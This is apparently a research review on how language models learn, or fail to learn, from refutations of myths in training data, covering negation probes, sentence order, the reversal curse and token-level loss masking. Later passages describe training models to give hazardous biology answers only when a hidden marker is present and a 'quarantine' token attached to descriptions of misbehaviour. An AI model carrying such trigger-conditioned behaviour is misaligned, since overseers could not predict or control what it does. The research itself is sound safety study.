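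A second probe suggests what went wrong. Laubrock trained it on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, it classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The direction it had learned represented whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". Such a model might represent "People do not use only ten percent of their brains" much as it represents the myth itself.

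The direction can also change from one layer of a model to the next. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on plain statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes labeled true negated statements false and false ones true, but by the middle layers they labeled both correctly. The model seems to represent the pairing first and combine it with the negation later. More capable models do this more consistently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on plain statements did no better than chance on negated ones in Llama 2 7B, for all six topics tested. In Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, they met the low bar of beating chance on all six.

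These results matter most for pretraining, which includes most of the refutations a model is trained on. A base model that ignores "not" is poorly equipped to learn from them, even if later training improves its answers. The perfect scores of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 show that pretraining alone can teach a model to account for "not", at least in short statements about geography.

Laubrock's experiments also help show whether learning to handle denials changes how a model represents a claim or only how it reaches a verdict. He copied internal states from the finetuned models into the base models at chosen positions and layers. In OLMo 2, copying only the states at the statement's words, at layer 12, produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying only the states at those words never produced more than 23%, and most of the improvement came from copying states at the words after the statement,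 where the model prepares its answer. Finetuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents the statement, but in Apertus it had mainly changed how the model reaches a verdict. Only a change in representation would be likely to help with a plain question, where nobody asks for a verdict.

### Telling mention from use, then and now

A refutation doesn't always contain a negation. It may just attribute the claim to someone and go on to the evidence, so the model has to distinguish mentioning a claim from asserting it. In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 mistook mention for assertion in 23% of replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake in only 8% of the replies, but it also classified half of the real misinformation as mere mention, so they rated GPT-4 better overall. GPT-4 wrongly classified replies countering misinformation or hate speech as harmful more often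 when it had mistaken them for assertions (16%, compared with 5% of the rest). Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors.

Models have since improved at related tasks. Llama 3.3 70B easily spotted the disclaimers on Slocum and colleagues' documents, and two base models made no mistakes on Laubrock's negated statements. Neither result comes from repeating the 2024 test, though, and the results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 show that recent models can still fail on a single "not".

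Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied the effect of mention during training. They wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being incapable. Models trained on these reactions more often chose replies that matched the belief, including in other kinds of situation. The researchers then presented the same sentences in four ways. The table gives the increase in matching replies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

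| Presentation of the training sentences | Increase in matching replies |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 |

The order was the same in two other models. The loss on held-out text fell by similar amounts in all four versions, so the models had learned the wording about equally well. As with the random tags, the frame still changed how far the learning spread. Even the worksheet, which only displays the thoughts as examples, left the models with 51–61% of the full effect. The thoughts were beliefs about the self, and none of the frames marked them as false, so a refutation might reduce the effect further. But the result suggests that marking a sentence as someone else's weakens its effect without removing it.

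### Understanding a refutation and learning from it

Models are better at understanding a refutation in the prompt than at updating correctly on one in training, though they still make mistakes with refutations in prompts. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured a particular answer. All three kinds of hint made the models more likely to choose that answer. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and if a source is never right, its suggestion is evidence against that answer. Yet the Qwen and Gemma models moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero. Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it.

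A hint that the answer was *not* a particular option did push the models away from it, so they responded correctly to a direct denial of an answer but not to information that discredited its source. If that holds more widely, "People do not use only ten percent of their brains" should be a clearer correction than "This claim comes from an unreliable advertisement". These models had only two or three billion parameters, but *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in a wider range. Models changed their views barely more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Bigger and newer models were better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, but no better at giving reliable sources more weight. Much of the problem was that the models judged sources poorly. When they rated a source first, the size of their change in view correlated at 0.46 with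 their own rating and only 0.09 with the source's actual reliability. However, a user told the models about each source, and they may have discounted the claims as hearsay.

A person can read a fact-check alongside the original claim and compare them. A language model has fewer chances to do this in training because it usually trains on the two separately. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject.

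Direct comparisons of prompting and training show a large gap in recall, though they test ordinary facts rather than refutations. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model recalled 80% of a set of facts when they were in its prompt and 30% when the researchers had written the same facts into its weights. A single update on a new fact had no measurable effect. Retrieval may explain some of the gap, as with the invented capitals that Jang and colleagues studied. One training step on an obscure fact-check may therefore teach a model neither the myth nor the denial, while many steps could teach it the myth's wording without the reasoning that refutes it.

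*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through finetuning and tested what they could infer from it. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt. Finetuned models can fail at simple logical deductions from their training texts, and a refutation often depends on the reader making such a deduction. For example, a text may say that a figure is wrong and leave the reader to work out what follows. A model can work this out when the text is in its prompt, but if it only saw the text in training, it may also need to have seen the conclusion stated.

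The comparison of prompts and finetuning also led to a remedy, adding the inferences a model makes from texts in its prompt to the finetuning data. For example, a model could read an article refuting the ten-percent myth, write out what follows from it, such as that damage to almost any part of the brain can cause harm, and then train on both the article and those conclusions. This would transfer some of the model's understanding of the prompt into its weights, along with any mistakes, such as a false conclusion it drew because it overlooked a "not".

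## Does it matter whether the myth or the fact comes first?

Putting the fact first probably helps a language model, because only the words before a myth can affect how the model predicts it. But the evidence is indirect, since a brief search found no experiment that trained models on the same refutations in both orders. Studies of people have found little difference between the two orders.

### Advice for human readers

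*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) recommends stating the fact first, warning that a myth is coming, mentioning the myth once, explaining how it misleads, and then stating the fact again. Opening with the fact lets the writer set the terms of the discussion. The handbook adds that when the fact is too complicated to state briefly, it may be better to start with why the myth is false.

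Lakoff's truth sandwich uses much the same order. In a CNN interview (2018), he argued that denying a claim still brings it to mind. His example was Richard Nixon, whose denial that he was a crook led people to picture him as one.

Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, compared the two orders in four experiments:

| Participants | Subject | Time of test | Better order |
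|---|---|---|---|
| 588 US adults | Climate change | Same session | Fact-first on one of three measures |
| 1,002 students on an online course | Climate change | End of the course | Neither |
| 99 online workers | The brain, alcohol, animals, hypnotism and flu | Same session | Neither |
| 197 undergraduates | The same five subjects | One or three weeks later | Myth-first |

Putting the fact first did better on only one question, which asked how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who had read the fact first estimated 89% on average, compared with 77% for those who had read the myth first. In the last experiment, people who had read the myth first believed the myths less and were less likely to reason from them. Both differences were small compared with the benefit of any correction at all. In that experiment,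 the largest effect size was 0.02 between formats and 0.28 when the comparison included uncorrected claims.

Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp later tested the truth sandwich on 1,046 people, using false claims about cancer. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025) reports that it worked very well, but no better than putting the myth first, whether people were tested immediately or two weeks later. *Beyond Belief Correction* suggests that a classic fact-check may be better for correcting beliefs, although the sandwich gave readers a more favourable view of fact-checkers' intentions. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), moving a general disclaimer to another part of a text giving advice also had no statistically significant effect on readers.

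We can learn little about language models from these results, because the main psychological explanations depend on reading one sentence after another. A reader who sees the correction second can compare it with the myth and revise what they just learned, and may later remember the most recent information most easily. A model does not update its weights between the sentences of a training text. Unless the text has been split, all its tokens contribute to a single gradient and one weight update, so the last sentence has no advantage from being the most recent.

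Lewandowsky and colleagues report that a correction does little damage even when it introduces people to a myth they had never heard. Training, however, pushes a model most strongly toward predicting a myth's words when the myth is unfamiliar. Leaving the myth out gave people no consistent benefit over stating it first, but it would avoid training a model to predict the myth's words.

### What changes when the sentences swap places

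The gradient for a text is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it. Let M stand for the myth and F for the fact, and treat each as a single token. Leaving out the label, the directions that make the two texts more probable are

myth-first: ∇log p(M) + ∇log p(F | M)

fact-first: ∇log p(F) + ∇log p(M | F)

In either order, training rewards the model for predicting both the myth and the fact. The order determines which one the model learns to predict without the other in its context. A plain question contains neither, so it resembles the text that precedes whichever claim comes first.

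The two-weight model gives a rough idea of how much the order could matter. Its weight *a* affects the myth's probability everywhere, while *b* affects it only after a cue. If the myth comes first with no cue, *b* has no effect, so training can raise the myth's probability only through *a*. Raising it to 95% in the text then raises it to 95% in the plain question too.

A correction that follows the myth does not prevent the model from learning the myth. The model predicts the fact with the myth already in its context, so it can learn the fact through another weight that applies only in that context. When the myth has a probability of 95% in answer to the plain question, the fact has only 5%, even though its probability after the myth is about 97%.

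In a fact-first text, the opening fact works like one of the plain true statements in the earlier mixture, so the result is the same.

The table extends the calculation to four layouts, assuming that every statement counts equally in training, that each context with a cue has its own extra weight starting at zero, and that all weights learn equally fast. Training stops when the myth's probability reaches 95% at its place in the text.

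| Layout | What precedes the myth | What precedes the fact | Myth in the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare myth, then denial and fact | Nothing relevant | The myth and its denial | 12% → 95% |
| "Myth:" label, myth, fact | The label | The label and the myth | 12% → 34% |
| Fact, label, myth | The fact and the label | Nothing relevant | 12% → 28% → 7% |
| Fact, label, myth, fact | The fact and the label | Nothing relevant the first time, then the fact, label and myth | 12% → 22% → 6% |

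Repeating the fact at the end makes little difference to the final figure, but it could still be useful because it teaches the model what to write after the myth. If a model trained on texts that stop at the myth starts an answer with "ten percent", it has no example of what to write next. Myth-first texts also provide that example, so a model trained on them might state the myth and then correct itself if the answer is long enough.

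These figures overstate the contrast for most real pages. Many fact-checks that seem to open with the myth have a headline denying it, so they are closer to the second row. If the software that prepares the training data discards the headline, they fit the first row again.

The calculation also treats the myth and the fact as competing answers to the same question, but a real correction may not be worded that way. "People use all of their brains" is a direct alternative to "ten percent." "Scans show activity throughout the brain" competes with it only if the model connects the two. Putting the fact first should therefore help most when the opening sentence answers the same question as the myth.

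An opening fact can also make the myth harder to predict. After a sentence saying that bakers preheat their ovens to 350°F, a model may predict "350" again where the myth has "450". Because "450" then has a lower probability, training pushes the model toward it more strongly. In the two-weight model, this corresponds to a negative starting value for *b*, which would make the temporary rise in the plain question larger.

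### Learning a fact in one direction

In probability theory, the order makes no difference. For any two pieces of information,

p(M) × p(F | M) = p(F) × p(M | F)

A fully consistent model that had learned the left side perfectly would also know the right side. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) points out that next-token training rewards a model only for predicting text in the order it is written, and that a model can do well in that order and badly in another. In the best-known case, the *reversal curse*, a model trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" can learn to answer "Paris is the capital of which country?" but not "What is the ..."

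Kitouni and colleagues trained models on pairs of made-up keys and values. Models trained with the standard loss gave the right value for a key 100% of the time and the right key for a value 0% of the time. The same happened with 10,000 fictional biographies, where the models could give a birth date from a name but never the reverse. With real Wikipedia text, Mistral 7B correctly answered 21% of questions that followed the order of the passage and about 5% of those that reversed it, roughly the same as at the start of finetuning.

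More recent work supports this account. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to left-to-right training rather than a misunderstanding of what the reversed relation means, and finds that training on both orders largely removes them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, find that a model can recall a fact in reverse only if training has required it to predict the answer to the reversed question. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions separately.

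Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They studied pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters using *influence functions*, which estimate how adding a text to the training data would change the probability of a particular output.

One test measured how much different training sentences influenced a model to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Both the name and the country were invented. Sentences that mentioned the presidency before the name had a high influence, even when reworded. Sentences that put the name first had much less influence, and deleting the presidency from them did not change it, so they had only made the name more likely and had not taught the model who was president.

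The effect also appeared in translation from English to Mandarin. When Grosse and colleagues put the Mandarin before the English in the most influential training texts, the texts' influence usually fell by a factor of at least ten. In one separate example, influence fell from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

One suggested explanation for why order matters is that the two orders train different layers of the network. A model starts processing the preceding words in its lower layers and forms its detailed prediction of the next word in its upper layers. Training on "The first President was George Washington" therefore changes how the upper layers produce the name. When the name comes at the start of the sentence, training changes how the lower layers represent it as input. Since the layers don't share weights, one change does not automatically produce the other.

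Grosse and colleagues caution that influence functions describe small changes around a model's final weights. A model could still learn to generalize across word orders during full training in ways the method misses. Kitouni and colleagues' results are useful here because they come from actual training runs.

All these experiments reversed the parts of a single fact, whereas a fact-first refutation reverses the order of whole statements. Their results apply to refutations in two ways, one of which concerns the verdict. A myth-first text trains the model to predict "This is a myth" after the claim, which should help when a user quotes the claim and asks whether it is true. A plain question doesn't quote the claim, so it gives the model no cue for the verdict. Testing a model only with "Is it true that...?" could therefore make myth-first training look safer than it is.

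The wording of the myth itself may also matter. In "People use only ten percent of their brains", the figure comes after "People use" but before "their brains". If the results on word order carry over, a model would learn the figure better from "The share of the brain that people use is ten percent", because the whole subject comes first, and less well from a sentence that starts with the figure. A writer might therefore be able to reduce the risk without moving the fact, but this is a guess based on experiments with true and invented facts, not refutations.

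### The advantage of the first sentence

Models also recall facts best from the start of a training document. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 chat models on the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. The training data also included questions and answers about most of the films. The researchers then asked the models about the other films and recorded which sentence of the summary had contained each answer.

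| Sentence containing the answer | 7B model | 70B model | 70B model, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40.9% | 65.3% | 70.8% |
| Second | 6.3% | 27.2% | 48.8% |
| Third | 8.1% | 24.4% | 43.8% |
| Fourth | 11.7% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Fifth | 11.6% | 22.5% | 38.0% |
| Sixth or later | 10.7% | 22.8% | 36.0% |

The first sentence of such an article often states something simple, such as who made the film, so later facts may be harder to learn regardless of their position. To separate difficulty from position, Saito and colleagues moved the original first sentence to later positions and trained new models. Accuracy on the same questions still fell sharply.

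The models had memorized even the later sentences, since they could predict the documents almost perfectly when given the preceding text. But when Saito and colleagues tested the moved sentence without the text that had preceded it in training, the models predicted it less well the later it had appeared. They had learned to rely on the earlier sentences, which a question doesn't include. This reliance is the real-world counterpart of *b* in the two-weight model, with ordinary preceding text as the cue.

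If refutations work the same way, models will learn the opening claim better, whether it is the myth or the fact. The usual newspaper layout would then suit models poorly, since it describes the hoax in the first paragraph and gives the verdict in the last. Repeating such articles may not help much, because when Saito and colleagues doubled the length of training, standard models improved on the first sentence but little on the others.

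*Denoising*, the method in the last column, randomly replaces some of the input tokens while still training the model to predict the original text, so the model can rely less on the exact words that came before. In the test with the moved sentence, it cut the loss of accuracy in the 70-billion-parameter model to less than two percentage points. In refutations, denoising should make a correction at the end of a myth-first article easier to recall, but it should also make a myth easier to recall when it comes after the fact.

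Saito and colleagues used simple, true facts and trained the models on each document about 100 times. The larger models did better at every position, but the 70-billion-parameter model with standard training still recalled less than half as much from the second sentence as from the first. Llama 2 is now an old model, and the gap might be smaller in current ones.

### Warnings that came first and failed

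The main evidence against relying on order comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which every document opened with a warning before the myth. The warnings did little to stop a model from learning plausible false claims, so putting the warning first was not enough on its own.

The two-weight model suggests a reason. The warnings said that the claims were false but did not state the correct facts. A text with a label and no fact pushes *a* upward at every step, and nothing pushes it back. The label's protection therefore wears off as training continues:

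| Myth's probability after the label | Plain question, plausible myth | Plain question, absurd myth |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 62% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 61% |

The absurd myth starts with *a* at −6 instead of −2, because the language model already has strong evidence against it. This roughly reproduces the pattern in the experiments, where the warnings reduced belief only in the most absurd claims. The agreement is weak support for this explanation, since the starting values are arbitrary and other explanations fit the same results.

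If the fact comes first, long training should have a different effect. In the two-weight model, each opening fact pushes *a* down, and after the early rise this outweighs the upward push from the myth, so more training then makes the plain answer more accurate. If that is right, a label before the myth gives the model something to attach the myth to, while a fact before the myth also gives it another answer to the question.

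The experiments with random tags give some support to putting a warning before the myth, since a tag at the end of a definition had less effect than one at the start. But those tags had reliably predicted which definitions agreed with other training data. A warning that a model has not learned to associate with falsehood may have no effect in either position.

The content of the cue can also matter more than its position, since an instruction to pretend worked better than a warning placed there.

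### How to test the two orders directly

A direct test would use invented claims, each paired with an invented fact that answers the same question. Researchers would write every refutation in the four layouts from the earlier table, keeping the sentences as similar as possible, and train a separate copy of the same model on each version. They would then ask each copy plain questions after 10, 100 and 1,000 documents, since a large early difference could vanish after heavy training. The versions being compared would also have to state the myth equally often and the fact equally often, so the sandwich would be compared with a myth-first version that states the fact twice.

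Such a test would also need a condition that adds an irrelevant sentence to the start of a myth-first text, because Saito and colleagues' results imply that almost any earlier text could make the myth harder to recall. If the irrelevant sentence protected the model as well as opening with the fact did, the benefit would come from moving the myth away from the start. If the fact worked better, its content would matter too.

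## Can training let a model read a myth without learning to repeat it?

Developers can keep a myth in the training text but stop rewarding the model for predicting it. This has worked for toxic comments and for the names of invented authors. The original experiments did not include refuted myths, which are harder to pick out of a text. The method could also leave a model unable to say what people wrongly believe.

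### Changing the loss on chosen tokens

Wang and colleagues call their method Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate, or SLUNG. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, developers can change the terms for a myth and leave those for its denial alone. A classifier first gives each token a label l, which is 1 if the model should not learn to produce the token and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes

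L = − Σ [ lᵢ × f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) × log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Tokens labelled 0 keep the ordinary loss. For tokens labelled 1, Wang and colleagues tried two choices of f. *Masked loss* sets f to zero, so these tokens add nothing to the total loss. *Unlikelihood loss* sets f to log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the token, so the loss grows as the token becomes more probable. Either way, the whole text stays visible, so the model can use the myth to predict what comes after it.

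Unlikelihood loss pushes a token's logit down with a strength of p, the probability the model already gives that token, whereas the ordinary loss pushes it up with a strength of 1 − p. The downward push is therefore strong for a famous myth predicted with a probability of 0.95, but for an obscure one at 0.001 it is so weak that unlikelihood loss does hardly more than a mask. The probability taken from the myth goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, so the correct answer gains much only if the model already favoured it.

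### Masking the ten-percent myth

For the running example, masked loss would work like this:

1. The classifier reads the full text, including "This is a myth", and labels the nine tokens of the first sentence 1.
2. The model reads all 21 tokens and makes a prediction at every position, as usual.
3. The software adds up the loss on the other 12 tokens. No term rewards or penalizes "ten percent" after "People use only".
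4. The gradient from "myth" still flows back through attention to the model's internal states at "ten percent" and "brains", since the model used them to predict the denial.

Masking gets around the order of the sentences because the classifier can read the denial before it decides what to mask.

The model still learns to write "myth" after the claim and to follow it with the correct fact. In the two-weight model, training on a bare myth with the ordinary loss raised the myth's probability as an answer to the plain question from 12% to 95%. If we instead mask the myth in the loss and train until the fact reaches 95% where it appears in the text, the myth's probability falls from 12% to about 8%. This drop comes entirely from learning the fact, so a text that only called the claim false would leave the myth's probability at 12%.

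It isn't always obvious what to mask. Masking only "ten percent" would still train the model to write "People use only", which needs some small figure to complete it. The denial "People do not use only ten percent of their brains" is true but contains the myth's words. Masking those words removes part of the correction from training, while leaving them unmasked trains the model to predict the figure. In long quotations, the classifier may also miss part of the myth. If it masks Uri Geller's claim in the Snopes article but not the argument he builds on it, the model learns to continue the claim with that argument.

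### Toxic comments and invented authors

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had filtered toxic text from its training data. They repeated the last 1,020 steps of its pretraining, about 4 billion tokens, after replacing some documents with Reddit text that had failed the toxicity filter. Of the roughly 212 million tokens of Reddit text, 97 million were in sentences that a classifier rated as not toxic, 81 million in sentences it rated as possibly toxic and 34 million in sentences it rated as definitely toxic.

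The masked version excluded both possibly and definitely toxic sentences from the loss. The unlikelihood version penalized only the definitely toxic ones, because penalizing the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse.

The researchers measured generation by scoring each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts for toxicity, and understanding by training linear probes to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The model trained on all the Reddit text with the ordinary loss wrote significantly more toxic text than any other. Both versions of SLUNG avoided this, and their probes separated the comments better than the ordinary model's did. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve the probes' performance, so the SLUNG models had learned something from the toxic text. However, a probe can find a distinction that the model doesn't use in its answers.

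Penalizing toxic Reddit comments with unlikelihood loss also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless ones. Its *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.4 with the ordinary loss and 17.1 with masking. Penalizing myths might likewise make a model worse at predicting true statements in similar words.

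A second experiment is closer to factual learning. Wang and colleagues finetuned OLMo 1B on statements about invented authors, labelling the authors' names 1 and all other text 0. They then asked the model questions about the authors.

| Training | Answers that contained an author's name | Fully correct answers | Answers with some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
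| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked loss | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The model without finetuning often copied names from the questions. The SLUNG models mostly wrote "he" or "she" instead, even though masking doesn't penalize names. They learned much of the information, but gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model trained with the ordinary loss.

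These questions contained the authors' names, so the masked words were in the prompt during the test. The equivalent for a refutation would be a user quoting the myth and asking about it. The experiment gives some reason to expect that a model could deny a quoted myth without tending to bring it up unprompted. It is weaker evidence about how a model would answer questions that don't mention the myth.

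### When the classifier makes mistakes

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They either masked the loss on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to catch nearly all medical text worked better in larger models, but worsened performance on other subjects.

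The 1 − p rule suggests why a few missed myths could do so much damage. Suppose that 100 refutations quote the same claim, that the model initially gives it a probability of 12%, and that each unmasked copy raises its logit by 1 − p. Without masking, the claim reaches 99% in that context. If the classifier catches 90 of the copies, the other ten still raise it to about 88%. The first few copies that the model trains on cause most of the increase, so masking the rest prevents little of it.

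If the classifier masks a true sentence by mistake, such as "Scans show activity throughout the brain", the model is trained to say that the myth is false but not to state the fact that refutes it. Applying unlikelihood loss to that sentence would be worse, because this loss most strongly suppresses tokens the model already expects, and in a true sentence those are often the right ones.

Myths are probably harder for a classifier to find than medical text, because medical text has its own vocabulary, while a myth and its correction share most of their words. Fact-checks with a "CLAIM:" heading should be easy, but a myth stated within a paragraph without quotation marks gives the classifier far fewer cues. It could still use the sentences that follow. Rathi and Radford's classifiers similarly read text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computers.

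Masking false tokens out of the loss may not be enough, even when every one is correctly labeled. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, point out that a model both learns to predict each token and uses it as context for later predictions, and that masking affects only the first role. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training text with wrong but plausible words and recorded each position. Masking the loss at those positions undid none of the damage, and made a GPT-2 model slightly worse. They then kept the ordinary loss and added a *reliability flag*, a learned signal attached to each wrong word that only later predictions could use. The flag undid 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in a newer model, SmolLM2.

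The failure of masking may not carry over to refutations. In a further test, a more plausible wrong word did more harm as context only when it didn't fit the text that followed. A myth does fit the denial that follows it, because someone wrote the denial as a reply. A flag could still help where an article quotes a long argument for the myth, by marking the premise as unreliable while the model learns to predict the argument.

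### Masking the marker instead of the myth

Developers can also exclude a warning from the loss while still training on the bad content. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, published in September 2026, did this with an invented "quarantine" token. The models received the ordinary loss on descriptions of misbehaviour but none for predicting the token, which is roughly the reverse of masked SLUNG.

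To test this choice, the researchers trained a second 120-billion-parameter model in the same way but included the token in the loss. After both models had trained on risky advice, the model with the masked token was "markedly safer" under an ordinary system prompt and slightly more capable. The researchers describe the reason as poorly understood. A model that never learns to write the token may be less likely to put itself into the context where misbehaviour is allowed, but the comparison doesn't test this.

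Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, also left their marker out of the loss, but did not compare this with including it. They put the marker before hazardous sentences in biology texts, then finetuned models to give the hazardous answer to a question when the marker was present and to refuse the same question when it was absent. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on hazardous questions without the marker fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while a general knowledge score dropped only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on refusals without the hazardous answers cut the general score to 47.9%.

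A version for myths could put a marker before each refuted claim and train the model to give the correct fact when the marker is absent. The marker would have to be a special token that users never need the model to write, because leaving an ordinary word like "myth" out of the loss would remove the training that teaches the model to call the claim a myth.

### Rewriting the refutation

Another option is to keep the ordinary loss and change the text. A rewritten version of the running example might read:

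> People use all of their brains, and scans show activity throughout them. The popular figure of ten percent is a myth.

This states the fact in full, in words that answer the plain question, and shortens the myth to a phrase. Putting the fact first probably helps too, though the model still has to predict "ten percent".

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried large-scale rewriting on harmful web text rather than myths. They had Llama 3.1 8B add context and explain the dangers, and told it to make each sentence safe when read in isolation. A similar rule for myths would reject "People use only ten percent of their brains" but allow "It is a myth that people use only ten percent of their brains." The myth would then still be labelled as false if the refutation were split between two training sequences, provided the cut fell between sentences.

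The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several data mixtures and gave them all the same safety training. They then finetuned the models on mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and tested how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
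| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

Deleting the harmful text made the models less safe than leaving it in, while rewriting it made them slightly safer. Complying with a harmful request is very different from repeating a false claim, so these results are weak evidence of how well rewriting would work for myths.

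*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a 2026 follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues, suggests that deleting less safe text also reduces a model's knowledge. A model pretrained only on the safest text answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, while one trained with rewritten text and refusals from the start answered 12.7% correctly. Their averages over seven benchmarks differed by only about one percentage point, and the experiment did not separate the effect of rewriting from that of the refusals.

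Besides requiring a model to process every document, rewriting can lose information. In one of Maini and colleagues' examples, a page about postcards of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. The part they print leaves out the year, the city and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. A refutation rewritten this way might omit who made the claim or what evidence they gave. The model could also drop a "not" and turn a denial into an assertion.

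### Adding plain true statements

Developers could instead leave the refutations as they are and add statements such as "People use all of their brains." In the two-weight model, with three such statements for every refutation, the probability of the myth as an answer to the plain question peaks at about 18% and ends near 2.5%, compared with 28% and 7% with one. Churina and colleagues' results with mixtures of true and false statements are consistent with this.

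This remedy needs no classifier to find the myth in each document, and it keeps the refutations intact. But the model still learns the myth as part of the refutation, so a question worded like a fact-check might lead the model to repeat it. Someone also has to know that the myth exists and what the truth is. For a claim that a fact-checker rates "UNPROVEN", there may be no plain fact to add.

Plain statements of fact would work well alongside masking, because masking removes the reward for predicting the myth and the statements supply an answer to the plain question. They would also make classifier errors less harmful by counteracting any myth the classifier missed.

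### Losing track of what people believe

A model rarely needs to write toxic comments, but users often have good reasons to ask about myths. A teacher might want a list of common misconceptions about the brain, and a fact-checker needs to know how a rumour is usually worded. If developers masked every mention of the ten-percent claim, a model might recognize the claim when quoted but fail to include it in the teacher's list. Unlikelihood loss would make this worse by training the model to avoid the words. Rewriting keeps a short version of the myth, but a model that has read only "the popular figure of ten percent" may not recognize all five versions in the Snopes article.

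Knowing less about a myth could also make a model worse at telling it from a similar true claim. Lee and colleagues taught models hazardous answers under the marker and varied how many of those answers were correct. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs.

Rathi and Radford's results seem to show the opposite. Models trained with placeholders instead of medical words later learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as models trained on everything. The researchers suggest that these models only had to distinguish words they had trained on from words they hadn't, which is easier than recognizing toxic language. Most myths, such as "People use only ten percent of their brains," contain only familiar words, so that shortcut wouldn't work for them.

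A compromise would be to exclude a myth from the loss when it appears as a bare assertion, but train on it normally when the text has already stated the fact and labeled the claim a myth, since a label alone gives less protection. The model could then learn to present the claim as a myth when repeating it.
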